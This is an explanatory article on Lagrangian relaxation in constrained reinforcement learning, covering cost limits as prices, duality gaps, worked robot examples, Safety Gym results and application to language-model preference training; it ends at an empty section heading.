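# Lagrangian relaxation and how constrained training turns hard limits into prices

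## The constrained learning problem

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise one score, the reward, while keeping another, the cost, under a limit. The cost measures something the designers want little of, such as collisions, wear on a machine's joints, or harmful answers from a chatbot. The usual way to enforce the limit is Lagrangian relaxation, a technique from mathematical optimization. It drops the limit as a hard requirement and instead subtracts the cost, times a multiplier, from the reward. The multiplier acts as a price on cost, and the method adjusts it during training until the measured cost settles near the limit.

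### Reward, cost and limit

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, so its behavior depends on the network's numerical weights. The policy acts for a period called an episode and collects reward along the way. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm estimates which small change to the weights would raise the average reward, makes that change (a gradient step), and collects a new batch with the updated policy. The algorithm receives only rewards as feedback and is not told which actions were right.

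OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated environments for training under constraints. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, a robot with one motor for turning and one for driving moves about a flat floor toward a marked goal, which jumps to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. The robot receives one reward for moving toward the goal and another for reaching it. Circular hazards are scattered over the floor. The robot can drive through them, and a straight line is often the fastest route. Each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on its total cost is 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5 percent of its time in hazards.

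Reward and cost conflict in these environments. Ray and colleagues ran a standard training algorithm on 18 of them, first ignoring cost and then with an adjustable penalty on it. The penalty cut the average excess over the cost limit to 2.6 percent of its original level, but it also cut reward to 24 percent.

The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on the path that led there. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward r and a cost c for each step, and the limit d. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of an episode and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is then:

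maximize J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. The expectation is taken over the random layout of the floor, any randomness in how the world responds, and the policy's random choice of actions. Many papers also discount later steps by multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues combine all of theirs into one cost, which is enough to show how the method works.

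Problems like this are common outside robotics. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the examples of a government that wants to slow a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. In both cases, the designer can maximize one objective and treat the others as constraints on the policy.

Ray and colleagues put a limit on cost instead of always seeking to reduce it, because safety requirements tend to saturate. Past some point, which the limit marks, reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A person has to choose the limit, and in research they often do so out of habit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium*, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still runs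 its navigation tasks for 1,000 steps with a limit of 25. The choice matters a good deal. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained the goal-seeking robot with a standard learned multiplier at two limits. Its average return, the total reward of an episode, was 22.8 with a limit of 25 and 6.6 with a limit of 10.

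### Why the limit is not simply a ban

An engineer can't directly forbid the robot to enter a hazard, because entering a hazard is not one of the robot's actions. At each step the policy sets two motors, and a thrust that is harmless on open floor can carry a fast-moving robot into a hazard a few steps later. The layout also changes with every episode, so a fixed list of forbidden places would immediately be out of date. To ban the motor commands that lead into hazards, the engineer would need a model of where each command leads, and the standard algorithms don't use one.

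In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use wear and tear on a robot's parts as an example of a hazard that may be impossible to limit with a rule about actions or states. The policy then has to learn to avoid the hazard from measurements that arrive after the fact. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must therefore keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

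Blocking unsafe actions is still an option when their effects can be predicted well enough. A filter between the policy and the motors replaces any command it predicts to be unsafe with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. The filter can work from the first day of training, but it is only as reliable as its predictions.

With a fixed penalty, the designer doesn't need to make predictions and can subtract, say, half a point of reward for every step in a hazard, then train as usual. But nobody can calculate beforehand which penalty will produce an average cost of 25. Ray and colleagues note that the robot learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and may be unable to learn anything if it is too large. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed penalty rates between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and found that the best rate depended heavily on the task.

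Lagrangian methods also subtract a penalty from the reward, but they learn the penalty rate during training. The designer sets a limit on the average cost, here 25 steps per episode in a hazard. The algorithm measures the average cost of the latest batch, then raises the penalty rate if that average is above the limit and lowers it if it is below. The designer therefore has to choose a limit with a plain meaning, rather than decide how much reward to subtract for each step in a hazard.

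### Preference training of language models

The same scheme applies to language models if we treat them as policies. The situation is the user's prompt, the action is the response, and an episode is usually a single response. But the reward is missing, because no formula measures whether an answer is good.

Developers fill the gap with a reward model. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many thousands of these choices. Then they train a second network to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that about 88 percent of people would choose the higher-scoring response. Reinforcement learning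 then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Left to itself, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people compared, and a policy that moves far from them can find odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each response y it subtracts

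β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

from the score, where π_ref is the model as it stood before this training and β is a number the developers choose. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was, the charge is about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's responses, the charge equals β times the divergence. In many systems β stays constant, which makes the KL penalty a fixed price on drifting away from the starting model.

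Cost functions can also come from human judgments. Ray and colleagues observed that techniques for learning a reward function from human data would work for cost functions too. They expected learned costs to transfer between tasks more easily than learned rewards, because a prohibition such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Language models can use a cost model, a network trained on people's judgments of harmfulness to score how harmful a response is. With a reward model for helpfulness, a cost model for harmfulness and a limit on the average cost, the chatbot's problem has the same form as the robot's.

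### Where the method comes from

The multiplier is far older than machine learning. The classical method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, finds the maximum of a function under an equality constraint by adding the constraint, times an unknown number (the multiplier), to the function. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz turned this method into a step-by-step procedure. Their 1957 paper *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* describes a game in which one player chooses quantities to maximize a payoff and the other chooses multipliers to minimize it. In a RAND paper of the same year, *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima*, they adjust the quantities and multipliers simultaneously in small steps, an approach they had first set out in 1951. They also report that Paul Samuelson had tried the process on a purely linear problem and got steady oscillations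 instead of convergence.

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that multipliers do not require smooth functions. His method may fail to find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one. Fisher (2004) dates the birth of Lagrangian relaxation to 1970, when Michael Held and Richard Karp applied multipliers to the traveling salesman problem. Arthur Geoffrion coined the name in 1974. Fisher's own interest began with the idea that an algorithm could mimic the way prices match supply with demand. In *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation*, Fisher (1985) explains the multiplier as a "price" charged for a scarce resource.

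Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave a unified treatment of the theory of constrained decisions that unfold over time. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Ray and colleagues used the book's formalism when they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration.

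### What the inequality leaves open

How well the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d works as a safeguard depends on which policy it applies to and which situations the expectation averages over. A training run produces a long series of policies. The simple robots in Ray and colleagues' experiments trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, which makes more than 300 successive policies. A proof that the average of such a series meets the limit does not necessarily cover the last policy, which is the one people use. The expectation also averages over all situations together, so a chatbot can meet its limit across all prompts while people who ask about one particular subject get far more than their share of the harm.

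A separate difficulty is deciding when the limit has to hold, which could be at every step of training, at the end, or only in a theoretical long run. A robot that learns in a real warehouse does its damage during training, whatever its final policy, so Ray and colleagues measure the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the finished policy. Even late in training, the limit may be met only approximately. When Spoor and colleagues trained the goal-seeking robot with a limit of 25, its average cost over the last 5 percent of training was between 25.5 and 30.8, depending on how they set the multiplier.

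A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode has the same J_C as one that spends 50 in half of its episodes and none in the rest. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, which can lead to riskier behavior. The limit also applies to the cost as measured. Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that a badly designed cost function merely moves the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the constraint. They reply that costs can also be learned from human data, but this helps only to the extent that the learned cost tracks the harm. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on whether it is checked against an average, an episode, a single response, or the harm that the cost was meant to represent.

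## How a limit becomes a price

Let P* be the highest reward J_R(π) that any feasible policy achieves. Searching only among feasible policies is awkward because a training algorithm cannot determine beforehand which changes to a network's weights will keep the average cost under d. With Lagrangian relaxation, the algorithm can search over all policies instead.

### The Lagrangian and its upper bounds

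Choose a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and define the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

A policy loses λ points for each unit of cost above the limit and gains λ points for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes L also maximizes J_R − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward for each step, so any standard algorithm applies.

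The dual function D(λ) is the highest value that L reaches over all policies, feasible or not:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Whatever λ we choose, D(λ) is at least P*. The best feasible policy has a cost of at most d, so the bracket in L is zero or negative, and subtracting λ times the bracket cannot lower the policy's score. Its Lagrangian is therefore at least P*, and D(λ), the maximum over all policies, is at least as high. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the same proof for minimization problems, where the bounds are lower bounds. The proof holds for reward and cost functions of any shape.

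Some of these bounds are loose. At λ = 0 there is no charge, so D(0) is the reward of the best unconstrained policy. At a very high λ, policies that stay below the limit receive a large credit, which raises the bound again. The tightest bound is the lowest, D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ), and finding it is called the dual problem.

However complicated the policies are, the dual function D(λ) is convex. For any single policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C(π), and D(λ) is the maximum of these lines. A search for its minimum therefore can't get stuck in a false one. The slope of D at λ is d minus the cost of the policy that is best at that λ. If that policy costs more than d, raising λ lowers the bound, and if it costs less, reducing λ does. Lagrangian methods can therefore adjust the penalty rate λ using only the measured cost.

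The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. When it is zero, the best price gives a bound equal to the constrained optimum.

### A robot that chooses its speed

Suppose a robot makes a single decision, its speed v. Its reward is 10v − v², because driving faster gets more done until haste starts to spoil the work. The cost, which might be wear on the wheels, equals v and must not exceed 3. With no limit, the robot would drive at 5 and earn a reward of 25. The reward is still rising at a speed of 3, so with the limit the robot should drive at 3 and earn 30 − 9 = 21.

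The Lagrangian is 10v − v² − λ(v − 3). Its slope in v is 10 − 2v − λ, which is zero at v = 5 − λ/2. (Above λ = 10 the robot stands still.) Inserting this speed into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

D(λ) = (10 − λ)²/4 + 3λ.

The slope of D in λ is 3 − (10 − λ)/2, which is zero at λ = 4, and D(4) = 9 + 12 = 21.

| Price λ | Speed chosen | Reward earned | Bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
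| 2 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 22 |

At a price of 4, the bound equals the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. The robot also drives at 3, although nothing forbids it from going faster. After the charge of 4 points per unit of speed, the robot maximizes 6v − v², which doesn't include the limit but is highest at v = 3.

Each row of the table gives the solution to a different constrained problem. A speed of 4 is the best choice under a limit of 4, and a speed of 2 is the best under a limit of 2. Everett proved this in general, and Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate his theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. If an option maximizes reward minus λ times cost, it has the highest reward of all options that cost no more than it does. This holds because any option with a higher reward at no greater cost would also have a higher value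 of reward minus λ times cost. Any solution found with multipliers is therefore optimal under some limit, though that limit may differ from the one the designer set.

### What the price measures

If the designer raises the limit from 3 to 3.1, the robot earns 31 − 9.61 = 21.39, a gain of 0.39. This is close to the estimate from the multiplier, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the designer lowers the limit to 2.9, the robot loses 0.41. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, the most a firm should pay for one more unit of a scarce material.

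The prediction is exact only for vanishingly small changes. For larger ones, it can overestimate the new optimum but never underestimate it. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive this by applying the bound to the changed problem. If the limit becomes d + u, the old multiplier λ* still gives an upper bound, which is P* + λ*u when the gap is zero. So loosening the limit by u gains at most λ*u, and tightening it by u loses at least λ*u. In the example, loosening the limit to 5 gains 4 points, while λ*u is 8.

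Now set the limit at 6. The robot prefers a speed of 5 anyway, so the limit makes no difference. The dual function becomes (10 − λ)²/4 + 6λ, which rises from 25 as soon as λ leaves zero, and the best multiplier is therefore 0. The general rule is called complementary slackness:

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0,

where π* is the best feasible policy. If the price is positive, the policy's cost is exactly d. If its cost is below d, the price is zero. The rule follows from the zero gap. The Lagrangian of π* at λ* is at most D(λ*), which equals P*. It is also P* plus a credit of λ* times the unused part of the limit, so the credit must be zero. The same argument shows that π* is among the policies that maximize the Lagrangian at λ*.

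Everett required the solution to use up every limit exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion allowed part of a limit to go unused wherever its multiplier is zero, and noted that a solution meeting this weaker condition is still optimal. When the multiplier is positive, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to build it into d.

### Why it works for sequential decisions

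The robot's reward is a concave function of its speed, meaning the curve bends downward everywhere. Boyd and Vandenberghe state that when the reward is concave and the cost is convex, the gap is zero whenever some option's cost is strictly below the limit. A small example shows that CMDPs do not have this shape.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not necessarily average their results. For example, a robot earns a reward of 1 if it gets through two doors. At each door it continues with probability q and otherwise ends the episode, so it earns q² on average. The policy with q = 1 earns 1 and the policy with q = 0 earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, with q = ½, earns an average of ¼ rather than ½.

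The solution is to describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. With discounting, this is the occupation measure:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a).

Expected reward is then the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same step for language models, writing expected reward and expected cost as products with an occupation measure in its convergence proof.

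Linearity helps only if some policy can produce the average of two occupation measures. In the corridor, if we average the occupation measures of always going on and always stopping, the robot gets past the first door in half of the episodes and goes on whenever it reaches the second. A single policy produces these frequencies if it goes on with probability ½ at the first door and always goes on at the second. It earns ½, the average of what the two original policies earn. In general, the policy that produces an occupation measure ρ takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

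The proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) builds on this fact. Here is the argument translated into limits on cost. Let P(d) be the best reward under limit d, and take the best policies for two different limits. A policy whose occupation measure is the average of theirs has a cost of at most the average of the two limits, and it earns the average of the two rewards. So P at the average limit is at least the average of the two values of P. The same holds for any weighted average, so P(d) is concave, even though J_R is not concave in the policy.

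A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. Let λ* be the slope of that line. A policy with cost J_C(π) can earn at most P(J_C(π)), so for every policy

J_R(π) ≤ P(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d) for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ P*. Since D(λ*) is also at least P*, the two are equal and the gap is zero. The curve P(d) is the frontier between reward and cost, and λ* is its slope at the limit. Researchers can trace the curve by training at many fixed penalties.

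When a chatbot gives one response to each prompt, we can count the whole response as one action. Its expected reward is then the sum of π(y|x)r(x, y) over prompts and responses, weighted by how common each prompt is. This sum is linear in the policy's probabilities, so we don't need an occupation measure.

### The conditions of the theorem

Paternain and colleagues assume that rewards and costs are bounded. They also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep its cost strictly below the limit. The condition fails when the limit is zero and the cost is never negative, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

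Pricing can fail if the robot instead earns √v, with cost v and limit 0. The limit requires it to stand still, but at a price of λ it drives at 1/(4λ²), because near zero speed its reward rises faster than the charge at any finite price. At a price of 10 its speed is 0.0025, and it stops only as the price goes to infinity. The condition matters less when there are finitely many states and actions, because the problem is then a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that for such programs a feasible solution is enough.

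The theorem also requires the limit to apply to an expected value, because only expectations are linear in the occupation measure. A probability is also an expectation, so the theorem covers a requirement that the robot cross an unsafe bridge in at most 1 percent of episodes. It does not in general cover a requirement that no episode's total cost exceed 25, unless the designer restates the requirement as a probability and enlarges the state to record the cost so far. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces averages with measures that weigh bad outcomes more heavily, and needs a further assumption for its relaxation to be exact.

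The remaining condition concerns the policies. The proof needs all randomized policies to be available, while a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore call a family of policies ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in any state. If rewards are at most B_r per step and costs at most B_c, the best bound computed with the network's policies lies below P* by at most

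(B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1 − γ),

where λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the factor at the end is 1. The shortfall is then at most one step's largest reward plus λ_ε times one step's largest cost, which is little beside the total of a long episode unless the price is high. If the limit is so tight that almost no policy meets it, λ_ε becomes very large and the guarantee is worth little.

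Paternain and colleagues tried this on a grid with two bridges. The short route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 percent probability. When they used a shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best route at each price, the gap vanished. When they took a single gradient step at each price, as practical methods do, the gap shrank more slowly, and in theory it is guaranteed only to end up near zero. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge. They then merged neighboring squares so that the policy had to treat them alike. Coarser merging widened the gap, and with very coarse merging the agent could not learn a successful policy.

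Neural networks therefore fall short of the theorem in two ways. First, Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in the literature may not be ε-universal for a small ε, since the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a policy cannot choose at random between steering left and steering right around an obstacle without sometimes steering into it. Language models are less restricted here because they give a separate probability to every possible next word or word fragment, but this alone does not give a value for ε. Second, D(λ) is a maximum over all policies, but gradient steps may settle on a policy that is only locally best. Paternain and colleagues assume that the training algorithm comes within some δ of the maximum, and δ then appears in their guarantee.

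Even a zero duality gap guarantees only that the best price yields the constrained problem's optimal value. Several policies may tie at that price, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can then fail to settle on an optimal one.

### Allocations that no price selects

Now suppose the robot has only three gears. It can stop, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 0. It can drive slowly, with a cost of 3 and a reward of 10, or fast, with a cost of 5 and a reward of 25. The cost limit is still 3, so the best permitted choice is to drive slowly.

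No price makes driving slowly the robot's best choice. At a price below 5, driving fast scores highest, and at a price above 5, stopping does. At exactly 5, stopping and driving fast both score 0 after the charge, while driving slowly scores 10 − 15 = −5. The dual function reaches its minimum of 15 at this price, so the duality gap is 15 − 10 = 5. On a graph of reward against cost, driving slowly lies below the straight line that joins the other two options. Each price sets the slope of a line lowered onto the graph from above, and that line always meets one of the other two options before it reaches driving slowly.

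Everett called these unreachable regions gaps. Brooks and Geoffrion write that for many practical problems, no multipliers meet a given limit exactly, although some may come close enough to be useful. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a later letter to the same journal, states that for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, multipliers can produce an optimal solution if and only if it is a corner of the convex region that the linear constraints define.

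A gap can also arise when choices are continuous. If speed can take any value from 0 to 5 but reward grows as v², each extra unit of speed is worth more than the last, so at any price the robot does best either at full speed or standing still. The best permitted speed, 3, earns 9, while the lowest bound is again 15. Another letter, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, used cases like this to dispute Everett's claim that his method is fail-safe. Each multiplier problem is easy to solve, but there seemed to be no way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the constrained solution. Everett's theorem still holds, since full speed is the best choice under a limit of 5, but this is of little use to a designer whose limit is 3.

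Randomizing closes the gap. If the robot drives fast in 60 percent of episodes and stops in 40 percent, its average cost is 3 and its average reward is 15, which equals the bound. Brooks and Geoffrion noticed that a problem becomes a linear program when it is extended to allow randomized choices, with expected values in place of fixed ones. The solution needs to mix at most one more option than there are limits. They added that where randomizing is acceptable, the problem should have been written that way from the start.

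CMDPs allow randomized policies and apply their limits to averages, so Everett's gaps do not occur in them. The robot still drives at 5 in most episodes, well above the 3 the designer intended. If every trip must stay within 3, randomizing does not help, and no price will make the robot choose the slow gear.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

The proof for CMDPs also assumes one fixed set of probabilities for where each action leads. A robot trained in simulation may meet other conditions in use, such as worn motors or a slippery floor. Robust constrained reinforcement learning therefore considers a range of possible dynamics. It measures a policy's reward under the dynamics worst for the reward, and it requires the limit to hold under the dynamics worst for the limit. In 2024 researchers still did not know whether the gap was zero in this setting. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization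 for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a two-state counterexample showing that the gap can be greater than zero.

The machine has two states, "work" and "service". It earns 1 for each step at work, and its discounted time in service must reach some required amount. At work it can stay or try to enter service. An attempt succeeds with a probability that may lie anywhere between 25 and 75 percent, and after one step in service the machine always returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, so the discounted time in the two states adds up to 2.

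If the success probability were known, each unit of service would take exactly one unit from work, and the frontier would be a straight line. In the robust version, reward is lowest when attempts succeed 75 percent of the time, because the machine then leaves work often, but the requirement is hardest to meet when they succeed only 25 percent of the time. Because these worst cases have different success probabilities, no single occupation measure describes both, and the frontier dips below a straight line in the middle.

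Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required service time of 1, but no policy can meet that requirement, since even always trying to leave guarantees only 2/9. Their formulas still give a gap at an achievable requirement of 0.1. The best policy then tries to leave 42 percent of the time and earns 1.727, while the lowest bound is 1.755. At the price that gives this bound, about 2.45, never trying and always trying tie for the highest score, and the 42 percent policy scores lower than both, as the slow gear did.

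The gap in this example is under 2 percent of the reward. Ma and colleagues note that methods based on multipliers may still converge to the best policy despite a gap, but the usual proof of convergence no longer applies. Their own algorithm uses no multiplier. It improves the violated quantity when the policy violates a requirement by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise improves the reward. On a small grid with slippery squares, it learned a longer, safer path, while a similar method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one.

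Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, had already shown how to bring the gap back to zero. They let the agent draw one policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end, and they average the worst-case results of the policies it may draw. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the agent now chooses among mixtures of fixed policies instead of policies that randomize at each step. In the two-state example, such a mixture reaches the bound of 1.755 by always trying to leave in 45 percent of episodes and giving the machine no service in the other 55 percent.

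## Why the right price alone may not give the right policy

A zero duality gap means that the best price λ* gives the right optimal value, but a developer needs a policy. The obvious way to get one is to train on r − λ*c as an ordinary reward. This works if the constrained optimum π* is the only policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that other policies may also maximize it, and those may break the limit.

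### A tie at the best price

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example. An agent starts in one of two states, left or right. On the left it can stay, which scores 0 on both reward and a second measure, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on the second measure. On the right it can only stay, which scores 1 on both. The second measure must average at least 0. This limit is a floor because the measure is a cost with the sign reversed. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and only the first step counts.

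Let q be the probability that the agent moves when it starts on the left. Its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8q, and its average second score is 0.2 − 0.8q. The second score meets its floor as long as q is at most 0.25. Reward rises with q, so the best permitted policy has q = 0.25 and earns an average reward of 0.4.

Now replace the floor with a price λ on the second score. A move earns 1 and costs λ, so it is worth 1 − λ. Below a price of 1 the agent always moves, and its second score averages −0.6. Above 1 it never moves and earns only 0.2. At exactly 1 it is indifferent:

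| Probability of moving | Reward | Second score | Total at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The lowest bound is 0.4, so the gap is zero and the optimal price is 1. But at this price, the policy that violates the limit does exactly as well as the one that satisfies it, so a training algorithm could return either.

Szepesvári calls the belief that the right price is enough the scalarization fallacy. With a single fixed reward, at least one best policy is deterministic. If training on r − λ*c always solved the constrained problem, every constrained problem would therefore have a deterministic solution. The problem in this example has none, because never moving earns too little and always moving breaks the floor. So whenever a constrained problem can be solved only by randomizing, some deterministic policy ties with the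 solution at the best price but fails to solve the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems often need randomized policies.

In a finite problem with n constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. But a designer who rules out randomizing altogether may lose as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Even checking whether any non-randomizing policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. Szepesvári grants that designers may still want to avoid randomizing, since a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees is hard to explain or hold to account.

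He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only an equally random strategy keeps the opponent from profiting by changing theirs. In the two-state problem, the opponent sets the price and tries to lower the agent's total. The opponent gains by raising the price if the agent always moves and by lowering it if the agent never moves. The only value at which the opponent can't gain by changing the price is q = 0.25, where the second score is 0. The right policy is therefore the one that is best for the agent at the current price and gives the opponent no reason to change it.

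### Dependence on the starting point

The obedient policy in this example satisfies the constraint only on average. The agent makes a move from the left in 20 percent of episodes, and every such move scores −1. Another 20 percent of episodes start on the right and score +1 regardless of what the agent has learned, so the average is 0.

How often the agent may move thus depends on where episodes start. If 90 percent of episodes start on the left, the same policy averages −0.125, and the agent may move only one time in nine. If all episodes start on the left, it may not move at all, and if half or fewer do, it may always move. In an ordinary unconstrained decision problem, one policy is best from every starting point. With the constraint, the designer has to know the mix of starting points before choosing a policy, and a change in that mix can make a permitted policy violate the constraint.

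One alternative is strict priority, under which any improvement in safety outranks any gain in reward. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, proved that under mild conditions this rule always has a best policy that doesn't randomize or depend on the starting point. If the second score has priority in Szepesvári's example, the agent never moves and earns 0.2, half of what the floor allows. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade against each other, which may be uncommon in practice.

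### The monitoring problem

Ties also arise in ordinary tasks that never end. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a base, R₀. From the base, it must go to one of the regions. In a region, it can stay or return to the base.

A good policy is easy to find by hand. If the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places. This meets both requirements exactly and leaves as much time for the base as the requirements allow.

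To find this policy using prices, we give the agent 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions together. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in a region with the highest weight and never returns to the base. The only remaining candidate is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Every step then earns 1 point wherever the agent is, so the right policy scores the same as every other policy and maximizing points can't identify it.

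No fixed weighting therefore leads training to the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that weighted sums of rewards cannot, and that methods that only adjust the weights do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

One remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state, so that the policy chooses each action based on both the situation and the current prices. During training, the algorithm draws situations and prices at random and rewards the agent according to those prices. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it produces a single network with a good policy for every price.

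The prices start to follow a rule only when the agent goes into use. They begin at zero. After each period of T₀ steps, the agent updates the price for region i:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − η · (a_i − c_i)),

where a_i is the share of the period it spent in the region, c_i is the required share and η is a step size. The price rises when the agent has neglected the region and falls when it has spent more time there than it had to. As long as the price stays above zero, it is a running record of the time the agent still owes. When the debt grows large enough, the agent moves to that region and stays until the price has fallen.

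In a simulation of the monitoring problem, the probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1, so the agent never used the right policy, but it still spent a third of its time in R₁ on average. Ordinary primal-dual training adjusts the policy and the prices together, so the policy has to learn its new behavior each time a price crosses 1. In the researchers' test, this took about 8,000 rounds, while the debt kept growing. The network trained on all prices switches immediately.

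Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the guarantee. It assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that the scores are bounded, and that the average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. It also assumes that the agent really does follow a best policy for each price. Then, with probability one, the agent's long-run average meets every requirement. Its expected long-run reward is at least

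P* − ηB²/2,

where B is the largest amount by which a single step's score can differ from the requirement. A smaller step size brings the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum.

The theorem covers the whole sequence of actions, not any single policy in it. If an engineer stopped the updates and kept the current policy, the agent might stay in R₁ forever. The update rule must therefore keep running while the agent is in use, and the agent needs a way to measure its scores outside training. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so the agent may fall well short for a while and make up for it later. That is acceptable for a patrol, but extra caution in one period does not undo harm done in an earlier one.

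In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions where it had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents, each with its own copy of the multipliers. It proves that these copies stay close to one another under mild conditions on the step sizes and the links between agents.

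### Whether one reward can express a limit

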